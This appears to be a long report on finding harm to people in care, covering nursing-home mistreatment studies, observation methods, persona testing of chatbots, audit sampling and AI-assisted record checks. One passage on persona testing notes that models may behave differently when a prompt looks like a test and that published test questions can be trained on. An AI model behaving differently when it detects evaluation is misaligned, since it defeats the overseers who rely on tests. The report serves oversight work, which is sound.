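The chair said that the hospital remained unsafe for a significant period after the abuse was found. The trust suspended so many staff that it had to bring in agency workers, most of whom lacked training in learning disability. By June 2026 police had reported 124 people to prosecutors, according to PSNI's *Statement following Muckamore Public Inquiry* (2026). In August two nurses received suspended sentences, The Irish Times reported in *Two nurses given suspended sentences over patient ill-treatment* (2026).

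The inquiry recommended that every such facility consider using cameras, and that people outside the facility analyse the footage. It would allow cameras in private areas only when they are in the person's best interests, which raises difficult questions of consent.

### Observing people who cannot be interviewed

Inspectors in England also have the Short Observational Framework for Inspection (SOFI), a structured method for openly observing people who cannot easily describe their care. The inspector sits in a shared space such as a lounge or dining room and watches up to five people. At regular intervals, typically every five minutes, she records each person's mood, what they are doing, and whether any contact with staff was good, neutral or poor.

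The results should be read person by person, because totals can obscure how one person is treated. An hour with five people gives 60 entries, 12 for each person. In an invented example, staff make 21 contacts in that hour, and 20 of them are warm, but all 20 are with four talkative residents. The fifth resident, a woman who cannot speak, is withdrawn in all 12 of her entries, and her only contact comes when somebody wipes her mouth without a word. An inspector who looked only at the totals could easily conclude that this is a good home, and one who wrote down general impressions might remember the laughter at the next table instead of her.

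As with other visible observation, staff may be kinder than usual while the inspector is there, although they can't easily make a withdrawn resident take an interest in life for an hour. Inspectors also stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms during personal care, when rough handling is most likely. Poor scores are therefore more informative than good ones, because staff who ignore someone in front of an inspector probably do so at other times too.

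Inspectors could extend the framework to AI by recording each time a device speaks or sounds an alarm, and how the person and the staff respond. If a companion robot talks to the withdrawn woman for 40 minutes, they should note whether her mood changes and whether staff take the robot's company as a reason to stay away.

### Testing conversational AI with personas

Nobody can secretly watch every chatbot user, so a tester can pretend to be a user instead. A test persona is an invented user, played by a person or a program, whose conversations with an AI system are examined for harm. This method puts no vulnerable person at risk, and the tester can repeat the same situation as often as necessary.

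A persona should start from documented traits, which clinicians and family carers can check. A label such as "confused old woman" tends to produce a caricature. Each trait then needs a situation in which it could lead to harm:

| Trait | What the tester does | A response to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets recent events | Asks several times in an hour whether to take the evening tablets | The product says yes each time |
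| Believes a dead husband is alive | Says he is late and she is going out to look for him | The product helps her plan the route |
| Tends to agree with others | Mentions a new friend who wants her bank card | The product treats her agreement as a considered choice |
| Cannot tell software from a person | Asks if the companion is real | The product claims to be human |

Some of these cases need judgement. For example, dementia carers disagree about whether to correct a woman who thinks her late husband is alive, since the truth may make her grieve again. The testers should write down which responses count as harmful before they see any, and ask people with experience of dementia to help set the rules.

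Testers should use the public product with an ordinary account and its usual settings. A test through a developer's programming interface may leave out the memory, voice recognition or warnings that real users get. In Thongbue Wongbandue's chat, the notice about AI scrolled off the screen after a few replies, which a test of the model alone could not have shown. Testers should also hold long conversations over several days, because a product that answers one question safely may comply after the tenth request or start to build on a false belief.

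As with the paired care notes, a second persona who makes the same requests but has no impairment shows whether a fault affects everyone or only people with the impairment.

Two people should then score each conversation without knowing which product or version it came from. The impairment can't be hidden from them, because it shows in the text. After an update, the testers run the same situations again and mix the old and new transcripts for scoring.

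The number of conversations matters because the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose that 3 of 50 conversations were harmful before an update and 10 of 50 after it. The rate more than tripled, but a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance in about one in 14 such comparisons. With 200 conversations per version and the same rates, the number of harmful conversations would rise from 12 to 40, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

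Repeated tests would be especially useful after a known failure. After Wongbandue's death, a tester posing every week as a user like him could have told Meta or a regulator whether the chatbot was still suggesting meetings to users.

Persona tests should find rare harm more efficiently than random sampling because they concentrate on risky situations. Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurs in 0.076% of Claude conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 53% chance of including even one case. But because persona tests focus on risky situations, their results do not show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. For example, 20% of persona conversations going badly would not mean that 20% of users with dementia come to harm.

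#### How realistic a persona has to be

Personas can be as misleading as the staged falls used to test fall detectors. A language model playing someone with dementia may write too fluently, remember something it should have forgotten, or explain its own confusion too clearly. It may also give up when the product refuses a request, whereas a real person might forget the refusal and ask again. A persona that announces its diagnosis also makes the test too easy.

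Testers can check for this if some people with dementia, or their representatives, agree to share real conversations. They could compare how often real users and personas repeat themselves, change the subject or leave a sentence unfinished. They could also ask clinicians to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. If the clinicians do no better than chance, the personas are at least superficially convincing.

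A stricter check is whether the personas expose the same failures that real users encounter. If reviewers find ten kinds of failure in the real conversations and the personas had exposed seven of them, the other three show which traits or situations the personas lack. This check matters more than whether clinicians can tell the persona transcripts from the real ones, because personas could pass that test and still miss most of the failures.

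Even a realistic persona has no life outside the conversation, so testers cannot observe effects such as packing a suitcase or no longer phoning a daughter. The test can show that a product encouraged something dangerous, but not whether a real person would have done it.

A published set of test questions resembles an announced inspection, because a developer can train a model to handle those questions well. New questions sent through ordinary accounts are closer to covert observation. Models may also behave differently when a prompt is recognisable as a test.

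Actors can also test systems that assess people, as they did in the small trial of Australia's home care funding tool. An independent tester could ask an actor to play a woman who says she cooks every day but has an empty fridge, then check whether the assessor's answers reflect what she says or what is in the room. The same actor could then repeat the assessment by phone.

### Watching an AI system in use

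Many failures happen when an alarm passes from the system to the staff. A fall detector may sound correctly while the only carer on duty is washing someone else, or staff may silence it from the office because the last nine alarms were false. An unannounced visit, preferably at night, can show which of these happens. The observer notes when each alarm sounds, who responds, how long they take, and whether they go to the room or just switch the alarm off.

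The observer can also stage a fall by lying down in an empty room with a detector. The manager should know about the test and make sure it doesn't draw staff away from someone in need. Suppose the device detects 75% of real falls, and staff reach the room within ten minutes in 14 of the 20 tests in which the alarm sounds. Only about 53% of falls would then bring help within ten minutes (0.75 × 0.70). The supplier's accuracy figure would not include the staff's response time.

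Staff will probably respond faster while the observer is there. The device's log can measure the difference, as the soap dispensers did. If the typical response takes two minutes during the visit but took nine on the same shifts the previous month, the longer time is the better guide to normal practice. A large gap would also be a reason to trust the rest of what the observer saw a little less.

An observer who accompanies a carer to write an independent account of a visit can also watch how the carer checks the AI-written note. The log also records how quickly the carer approves each note. A 300-word note takes more than a minute to read at normal speed, so a carer who approves most notes within ten seconds cannot be reading them properly.

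A manager could test this checking directly by planting errors in notes about invented residents in a training copy of the system. If staff correct 26 of 40 planted errors, their checking has a sensitivity of 65% for errors of that kind. Staff will read more carefully when they know they are being tested, so it is better to tell them that such notes will appear from time to time, without saying when. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as leaving out a complaint of pain that the carer can hear in the recording, because omissions are easier to overlook than a wrong name.

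## Comparing the methods on the same residents

Most of the studies described so far tested one or two methods, in different places and on different kinds of harm, so they do not show which method finds the most harm. Researchers in New York compared six methods on the same nursing home residents over the same two weeks. The homes' own incident reports identified nobody, and the two methods that identified the most residents rarely identified the same ones.

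### The six methods

*Documentation of Resident to Resident Elder Mistreatment in Residential Care Facilities* (Lachs, Teresi and Ramirez, 2014) studied mistreatment of residents by other residents. This includes hitting, screaming, racial insults and sexual advances, but also walking into someone's room uninvited or going through their belongings. It counted everyone involved, whether as victim or aggressor.

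The published results cover 1,405 residents of five large homes in Manhattan and the Bronx. Lachs and Teresi (2017), who deposited the data, explain that they drew six homes at random from 21 with at least 250 beds, leaving out homes with severe deficiencies. Five of the six agreed to take part. Relatives or guardians could consent for residents who were unable to, so the study included people with advanced dementia.

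Interviewers asked residents how often each of 22 specific acts had happened in the past two weeks. They also asked the nursing assistant mainly responsible for each resident about the same acts, whether or not the resident could speak.

Shift coupons were small pads that nursing staff carried in their pockets. A carer who saw an incident wrote down when and where it happened and who was involved, tore off the sheet and dropped it in a box at the nursing station. According to *Resident-to-resident elder mistreatment (R-REM) intervention for direct care staff* (Teresi, Silver and colleagues, 2020), nurses designed the original coupon as a quick, anonymous way to report adverse events.

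Researchers stationed in the homes filled in an event log when they saw an incident or when a resident or staff member told them about one. They then asked people who knew about the incident how it had started and whether the room had been noisy or crowded. Many of the logged incidents had therefore first come up in an interview and were not separate discoveries.

Finally, a reviewer searched the residents' charts, including nursing notes and care plans, and the researchers checked the homes' incident reports.

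| Method | Residents identified | Identified by this method alone |
|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews | 166 | 108 |
| Resident interviews | 122 | 85 |
| Event logs | 87 | 10 |
| Shift coupons | 75 | 31 |
| Chart review | 5 | 2 |
| Incident reports | 0 | 0 |
| Any method | 335 | 236 |

Together the methods identified 335 residents, or 24% of the total. Of these, 236 (70%) were identified by only one method, and none by more than four.

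### Why residents and staff named different people

The two sets of interviews identified 280 residents, but only eight appeared in both. Staff named 12% of all the residents they were asked about, but 7% of those who had reported an incident themselves.

One reason is that residents and staff noticed different things. The table shows the kinds of incident each method detected. The columns add up to more than 100% because some residents were involved in more than one kind.

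| Kind of incident | Resident interviews | Staff interviews | Shift coupons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 59% | 75% | 87% |
| Physical | 11% | 22% | 31% |
| Other, such as entering a room or taking belongings | 65% | 43% | 21% |

Carers mostly used the coupons to report shouting and violence, which are easy to notice. Residents more often described intrusions, which can easily happen when no carer is nearby. Karl Pillemer, who worked on the research, adds in slides for Consumer Voice's *Resident-to-Resident Elder Mistreatment in Nursing Homes* (2016) that incidents often start or get worse because staff are absent. Staff may also avoid aggressive residents or, like the Norwegian managers, come to see their behaviour as normal.

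Staff also tended to name the residents who caused trouble. On a scale of disturbing behaviour, the residents they named scored twice as high as the others (17.5 against 8.8). Residents who reported an incident themselves scored about the same as those who did not (8.6 against 8.3). If one woman screams at another, the nursing assistant may name the woman who screamed, while the interviewer hears about it from the woman she screamed at. Both methods have then detected the same event, but a count of the residents identified by both shows no overlap.

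The timing of the interviews may have reduced the overlap further. In *The Prevalence of Resident-to-Resident Elder Mistreatment in Nursing Homes*, Lachs, Teresi and colleagues (2016) interviewed staff first and residents usually within the next two weeks. Each interview covered the previous two weeks, so the answers could be about partly different periods.

Sources can also disagree about lasting symptoms. The IMPACT Collaboratory, an American dementia research programme, describes a comparison of staff reports of residents' distress with the homes' official assessments. The two agreed only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the symptom, and agreed least about wandering.

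### How much each method found

A panel of experts reviewed the evidence about each resident whom any method had identified. For the whole study, it had seven members, with backgrounds in geriatrics, nursing, psychology, law and social gerontology. In the five urban homes it confirmed 298 residents as cases. The table compares each method with the panel's decisions:

| Method | Published sensitivity | Confirmed cases found | Share of all 298 | Positive predictive value |
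|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident interviews | 0.60 | 117 | 39% | 96% |
| Staff interviews | 0.54 | 158 | 53% | 95% |
| Event logs | 0.23 | 68 | 23% | 78% |
| Shift coupons | 0.16 | 48 | 16% | 64% |
| Chart review | 0.01 | 3 | 1% | 60% |
| Incident reports | None given | 0 | 0% | None |

The published figures, which rank resident interviews first, cover only residents who completed one. Of the 1,405 residents, 671 were not eligible for the interview, and another 64 did not complete it because of refusal, illness or other reasons. Among the 670 who completed it, the interviews found 117 (60%) of the 196 cases the panel confirmed. The panel confirmed another 102 cases among residents without a completed interview. When these are included, resident interviews found 39% of cases, and staff interviews rank first.

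The methods differ most where residents are most impaired. Only 34 of the 146 residents of segregated dementia units completed an interview, and ten of them reported an incident. Staff interviews identified 37 residents of these units, and shift coupons identified 21. Among the 60 residents whose speech was limited to about half a dozen words or fewer, staff interviews and coupons each identified five, and resident interviews identified one. Asking staff can reach people who cannot speak, but the study cannot show how many cases staff missed among them.

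The two kinds of interview had at most eight confirmed cases in common, so together they found at least 267 of the 298, or about 90%.

#### What the panel could not see

The panel judged cases using evidence from the same six methods it was helping to evaluate. If nobody reported or recorded an incident, the panel could not confirm it. Each sensitivity is therefore a share of the cases the methods found together, and the true values must be lower. If the methods together found half of the real cases, staff interviews would have found about 27% of all real cases, not 53%.

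The panel may also have been too strict with the coupons. It rejected 27 of the 75 residents identified by coupon, compared with 13 of the 288 identifications made in interviews. Some of the coupons may have been wrong, but a few words on a small sheet also give a panel less information than an interview does.

In the full study of ten homes, the panel also reviewed a random sample of 263 residents whom no method had identified. It confirmed that 259 were not cases. Even if the other four were, the methods would have missed only about 23 cases among all 1,503 such residents. But the panel reviewed the same six sources, so this check could only catch mistakes in sorting the evidence.

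The report's tables are slightly inconsistent about incident reports. In one table, they identified nobody, while another lists them as the most influential source in three of the panel's decisions and as one of several in a fourth. The difference may be because the panel could consider material from a week before and after the study period. Even four cases would be only 1.3% of the total, which would still put incident reports near the bottom.

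### An estimate larger than the number of residents

When two methods search for the same cases, their overlap can sometimes show how many cases both missed. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With *n*₁ in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated total is

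*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If the residents' reports are the first catch and the staff's reports the second, the estimate is 122 × 166 / 8, or about 2,530 residents involved in mistreatment, which is more than the 1,405 residents in the study.

If staff had picked 166 of the 1,405 residents at random, about 14 of them would have been among the 122 who reported an incident. The actual overlap was eight, and any overlap smaller than 14 produces an estimate larger than the number of residents. A count that small could have been different by chance, but even an overlap of 12 would have given an estimate of about 1,690.

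Capture-recapture assumes that the two lists cover the same people and period, and that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. The New York lists violated both assumptions because staff named disruptive residents, residents described intrusions that staff had not seen, and the interviews could cover different weeks.

Another problem is that resident interviews could not identify anyone who was unable to take part. Suppose *A* harmed people can be interviewed and *B* cannot. Staff report a share *q*ₐ of the first group and *q*ᵦ of the second. If the lists are otherwise independent, the formula gives on average about

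*A* + *B* × (*q*ᵦ / *q*ₐ).

This is correct only if staff are equally likely to report harm to both groups. In a hypothetical group of homes, 100 harmed residents can be interviewed and 100 cannot. Of those who can, 60 report the harm themselves. The table shows what happens as staff report fewer of those who cannot:

| Staff report, of those who can be interviewed | Staff report, of those who cannot | On both lists | Estimated total | True total |
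|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 120 | 200 |
| 50 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 200 |

The estimate in the last row leaves out the people who cannot speak, and nothing in the two lists shows that they are missing. Estimates based on duplicate reports fail in the same way.

An analyst could limit both lists to people who completed an interview, but the result would apply only to them. This would not fix the New York estimate either. The published tables do not show how many of the 166 residents named by staff had completed an interview. If the rate was the same as for all residents, about 79 had, and the estimate would be 122 × 79 / 8, or about 1,200 people, which is more than the 670 who completed an interview.

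### More nursing homes and assisted living

The 2016 paper by Lachs and colleagues adds five suburban homes, for a total of 2,011 residents, and covers one month. The panel confirmed 407 cases, or 20.2% of residents. Resident interviews found 60.1% of cases, staff interviews 49.9%, event logs 31.7% and shift coupons 18.4%. The 60.1% probably again covers only residents who were interviewed. Chart review found three cases and incident reports none, although 115 residents had been involved in physical incidents.

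Residents with more severe cognitive impairment seemed to be involved less often. The rate was 25.8% among those with no impairment and 6.6% among those with very severe impairment. Lower mobility probably explains some of this, since people who cannot walk are less likely to get into a confrontation. But the most impaired residents also could not be interviewed, so the study had one fewer way to find their cases.

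In 2014, the panel confirmed cases among 29% of the residents who completed an interview and 14% of the others. Without the cases that only resident interviews identified, the first figure falls to about 17%. Also excluding cases identified only by an interview and an event log lowers it to 14%, and those logs may just have recorded what the resident said. The missing interviews could therefore account for the whole gap, and the residents without one may have been no safer.

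A later study of assisted living, where residents are usually more independent, did not find the same decline. *Estimated Prevalence of Resident-to-Resident Aggression in Assisted Living* (Pillemer, Teresi and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same methods on 930 residents of 14 facilities in New York state. In one month, 15.2% were involved in aggression. The rate was 19.0% among people with no cognitive impairment and 25.0% among those with very severe impairment. However, only about half of the residents had a cognitive score, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

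Over a year, the methods in that study identified 217 residents. Staff interviews found 57% of them, resident interviews 29%, event logs 29%, shift coupons 14% and incident reports 5%. These percentages count everyone identified, including people who could not be interviewed, so they support ranking staff interviews above resident interviews. The researchers did not use a panel because its decisions in the nursing homes had almost always matched the interviews. This saved work but left no separate check on individual cases.

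Both studies took place in one state and mainly in larger facilities. KFF Health News notes that there is little research on how common such incidents are nationally.

### Which results should apply to AI

The poor result for incident reports should carry over to harm from AI, which is usually harder to recognise than a quarrel between residents.

Chart review could find much more harm than it did in New York if the harm needed treatment. The trigger tool used in skilled nursing facilities had a sensitivity of 87% for such harm, which staff are more likely to write down than a quarrel. An auditor reading charts is therefore more likely to find a broken hip after a missed alarm than a companion app's bad advice. The low New York figure also cannot be used to estimate how much harm device logs or saved conversations would reveal, because these do not depend on a carer deciding to write something.

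Staff interviews should not automatically come first. In New York, staff described what they had seen other people do. But staff cannot see how an algorithm set a resident's hours of care, and they may be less open about errors in AI-written notes that they approved themselves.

Residents who can speak may be the best source on private conversations with AI, as they were on intrusions that staff missed. This applies only if they recognise that something is wrong, and Thongbue Wongbandue did not.

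Shift coupons would be easy to adapt. A carer could use one to note that an alarm had failed or that a summary had left out a complaint of pain. The coupons had low sensitivity in New York, but training could raise it by getting staff to report more. Teresi and colleagues say that training increased recognition and reporting of mistreatment in an earlier nursing home trial.

The overlap between sources is probably low for AI harms as well, so a deployer should not wait for a second source before investigating. Of the residents identified by only one source, the panel confirmed at least 80 of the 85 from resident interviews and at least 100 of the 108 from staff interviews. A rule requiring two sources would have discarded these confirmed cases.

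## Combining the methods to monitor a deployed AI system

In an invented example, a care company uses an AI system to summarise the daily notes on its 2,000 residents, and staff plan each resident's care from the monthly summary. The company doesn't know that every month the summaries leave out or distort something important about 60 residents (3%), who go without care they need as a result.

If 2% of these harms lead to a complaint, managers will receive an average of 1.2 complaints a month. In about 30% of months (0.98⁶⁰), they will receive none. In a month with one complaint, they could easily conclude that the system had made only one mistake.

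### How many records to audit

An auditor could choose residents at random, compare each summary with the original notes, and ask staff what care the resident received. Assume that this audit has a sensitivity of 0.6, which is also the highest published figure for a single method in the New York nursing homes. Each record then has a 1.8% chance of producing a real finding (0.03 × 0.6), and the chance that *n* records produce at least one is

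1 − (1 − 0.018)ⁿ.

This reaches 95% at 165 records. A less sensitive audit or a rarer harm requires many more:

| Sensitivity of the audit | Records needed if 3% are harmed | Records needed if 1% are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 110 | 332 |
| 0.6 | 165 | 498 |
| 0.3 | 332 | 998 |

The auditor will also raise false alarms. With a specificity of 0.98, an audit of 200 records produces about 3.6 true alarms (200 × 0.03 × 0.6) and 3.9 false ones (200 × 0.97 × 0.02). Even if the system harmed nobody, the audit would produce four alarms on average, so someone has to investigate each alarm before the company counts it as a harm.

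### Recovering the true rate

The share of records that raise an alarm, or apparent rate, mixes true and false findings:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the apparent rate is 3.74%, and (0.0374 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.98 − 1) gives the true rate of 3%. If an audit of 200 records produces exactly four alarms, the estimate is zero. With fewer alarms, the estimate is negative, and the auditor should report zero.

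One month's audit gives only a rough estimate, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points even if the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. After 12 such audits, or 2,400 records, the margin is about 1.3 points. If investigators can determine with certainty whether each alarm is correct, specificity becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity. The margin for one month then falls to about three points.

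In practice, the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases where the truth is known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and gave a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. Write *a* for the apparent rate, *θ* for the true rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. With *n* audited records, *m*₁ known harmed cases and *m*₀ known unharmed cases, the variance of the estimate is approximately

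[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

When harm is rare, (1 − *θ*)² is close to 1 and *θ*² is close to 0, so the auditor should devote most of the checking to specificity. If the auditor has checked the method on 50 harmed and 200 unharmed residents, the margin after a year is about 3.6 points instead of 1.3. Checking it on 2,000 unharmed residents instead of 200 reduces the margin to about 1.8 points. If the true specificity is 0.97 but the auditor assumes 0.98, the estimated rate of harm rises from 3% to 4.7%.

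Lee and colleagues also show that the known cases need not contain the same share of errors as the records under audit. This helps when harm is rare, because the auditor can collect extra harmed cases. But the method must detect harm equally well in both sets, which is doubtful if the known cases all come from people who can speak.

No formula can correct for harm that is missing from the known cases. If the experts who classify those cases overlook half of all harm, an audit with an apparent sensitivity of 0.6 has a true sensitivity of 0.3. The corrected rate would then be about 1.4%, less than half the true rate.

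### Using AI to check every record

A random sample estimates how many people the system harms but misses most of them. The audit of 200 records finds three or four of the 60 harmed residents. To find more, the company could have a language model compare all 2,000 summaries with the notes.

A simple version of this would probably fail. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of medical notes, with a single error in one note of each pair, and asked models to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. Eight versions of the check scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

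The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes, while another detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both did worse when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note.

If these rates held for the care company, the more cautious version would find about 15 of the 60 harmed residents and raise 52 false alarms. The other would find 22 and raise 120. Either would help more people than the human audit does, but would require more investigations. Neither would estimate the rate of harm well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as sensitivity + specificity approaches 1, and both versions would need more than six times as many records as the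 human audit for the same precision. The company should therefore use the model to look for harmed people and a random sample to estimate how many there are.

### Designing the programme

#### Record who was exposed, and when

For every resident, the company should record the date of each summary, the software version used, who approved the summary and which decisions relied on it. Without these records, the company cannot draw a sample, make a before-and-after comparison or contact the people affected when it discovers a fault.

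The supplier might not disclose which version is running. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial tools that write medical notes and could not get a version identifier for any of them. They could only date the notes, which they collected in June and August. A buyer should require version numbers and advance notice of updates in the contract.

#### Oversample people with no relatives and no speech

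A random sample gives everyone the same chance of selection, including people who never complain. But if 100 of the 2,000 residents have no relatives and cannot speak, a sample of 200 will include only about ten of them. If the system harms 12 of these 100 residents and 48 of the other 1,900, the sample will include, on average, only 1.2 of the 12.

If the auditor instead checks all 100 and a random 100 of the others, the audit should find about seven of the 12. The auditor then needs to weight the results, because the smaller group makes up half of the sample but only 5% of residents. The correct overall rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2.5%, or about 3%. Without the weights, the auditor would report over 7%.

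Errors may be worse in this group because someone who cannot speak will usually have a carer present. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 38% of the 141 who used AI note-taking said it made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. The auditor should also estimate sensitivity separately for these residents, since their notes may contain fewer clues.

#### Choose methods that fail for different reasons

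Combining methods helps most when they miss different cases. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate as systems are added.

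More AI reviewers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem of missing information. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about official decisions. It simulated errors in American food benefits, including some types that the AI could not detect. When the AI flagged every detectable error and officials reviewed only those flags, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors but officials also reviewed ordinary cases, 25 jurisdictions reached it.

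#### Keep the auditor independent

An auditor's standard for confirming errors can greatly change the result. In their test of three note-writing tools, Fox and colleagues had an AI model propose possible errors in 565 notes. The same model and one from another company then checked the more important candidates. They confirmed 9.3% of a sample of these candidates under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure. A company that chose the standard after seeing the results could therefore greatly raise or lower the failure rate it reported.

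The auditor should therefore publish the standard before starting, and neither the supplier nor the manager who bought the system should choose or dismiss the auditor. Fox works at Composo, which runs automated checks of AI output, so these researchers also have an interest in the subject. But they released their instructions and findings, which lets others repeat the work.

Internal audits can still produce useful evidence. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the British Home Office checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews and found that 45 failed. The department did not publish these results. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary that the decision maker reads. An independent auditor with a duty to publish would at least have told the asylum seekers' lawyers that about a fifth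 of the sampled summaries had failed.

#### Log overrides and objections in free text

The company should save the AI's draft, the approved version, the time staff spent on each summary, and their reasons for any change. It should include a free-text box for those reasons because staff may notice a problem that no menu lists. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a hospital learns from clinicians' comments and edits that its note-writing tool makes mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule.

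Editing habits vary too much for a simple count to be informative. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 143 of 960 AI-written notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, and heavy editing may just be a matter of style. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with a review of individual cases.

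The company also has to make it easy for staff to disagree with the system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a participant discussed Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. Caseworkers officially have the final say, but the participant suggested that they may be short of time and have to justify any disagreement in a report, which quality assurance staff then check. If only disagreement requires a report, busy staff will tend to agree. Also asking them for a sentence of explanation in a random selection of cases where they agree would make the burden more even.

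#### Decide in advance what stops the system

Managers should agree on a stopping rule before the system goes live, because they may be tempted to explain away harm once they find it. Dai and colleagues' reporting scheme likewise defines how findings lead to action. They describe how OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, about a week after release, because many users complained online about the same problem. Hardly anyone will post about a missing sentence in a care summary, so the stopping rule must not depend on public complaints.

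Suppose it will tolerate harm to 1% of residents a month because an earlier audit found that summaries written by staff caused about that much. It decides to stop the system if investigators confirm at least four harms in a monthly sample of 200 records. If the true rate of harm is 1%, the chance of stopping in any one month is about 3%. If the true rate is 3%, the chance is 48% in one month and 86% over three months. Sampling 400 records with a threshold of six confirmed harms would raise the monthly chance of stopping at the 3% rate to 72%.

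Even a 3% monthly risk of a false stop adds up to about one in three over a year. To reduce this risk, crossing the threshold could suspend the summaries during a larger audit, and the stop would become permanent only if that audit confirms the result. A single death or serious injury that investigators trace to a summary should suspend the system immediately, whatever the rate.

The rule also has to specify what replaces the system. Staff can go back to reading full notes, although this takes time. Switching off a faulty fall detector without arranging extra checks could cause more harm than leaving it on.

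### Whether human review makes an audit unnecessary

The count of 60 harmed residents already accounts for staff review of every summary, because it includes only residents harmed by errors that staff missed. If staff catch a third of harmful errors, the original drafts must have contained harmful errors about 90 residents.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 American primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

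Wrong advice from AI can also make experts perform worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

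Other studies are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. The evidence on judgement is also mixed. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, American child welfare staff narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

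The studies measured different tasks, but applying their results to the 90 faulty summaries shows how much depends on the quality of review:

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Residents still harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians editing AI replies | 33% | 60 |
| Clinicians looking for omissions with the source beside them | 50% | 45 |
| Staff correcting speech-recognition notes | 88% | 11 |

The middle row uses a figure that Fox and colleagues cite in their study of AI judges and consider optimistic. It comes from *CARE* (2026), which tested a tool that flags possible errors in medical summaries. With the flags, all three clinicians in the study identified more of the omissions. This is promising, but three people are too few to show how well the tool would work in practice.

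These reviewers were mostly doctors, so the results may not apply to care staff. A carer who has just visited a resident may remember what an AI-written note leaves out. Nobody has that memory for a monthly summary of notes by a dozen colleagues, so a reviewer must check it against the original notes. Contributors to Lacey's discussions asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy service.

Oversight also depends on which outputs reach reviewers, according to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services. If the company sends staff only the summaries that the software marks as uncertain, they will never see mistakes in the summaries it doesn't mark.

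Human review is still worth having because it can prevent harm, whereas an audit usually finds harm afterwards. The audit shows how well the review works. The company could start by planting errors and measuring what share its own staff catch, instead of using the rate from a study of doctors.

### The best pair of methods for each use

No study has compared pairs of methods on AI systems used in care, so the choices below are based on what each method can detect and on the results from nursing homes and hospitals.

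| Use of AI | Best pair | Harm the pair still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting entitlements | Blind reassessment of a random sample, and follow-up of people whose care was cut | Needs that assessors do not recognise and that cause no measurable decline, such as loneliness |
| Writing and summarising records | Comparison of notes with recordings or original notes, and an independent observer at some visits | A slight bias against one group that looks acceptable in each individual record |
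| Monitoring for falls | Matching of device logs with hospital admissions, and unannounced staged falls | Minor falls of a kind that nobody can stage realistically |
| Conversation | Tests with personas, and reading of randomly chosen users' histories | Effects outside the conversation, and use of products that nobody knows about |

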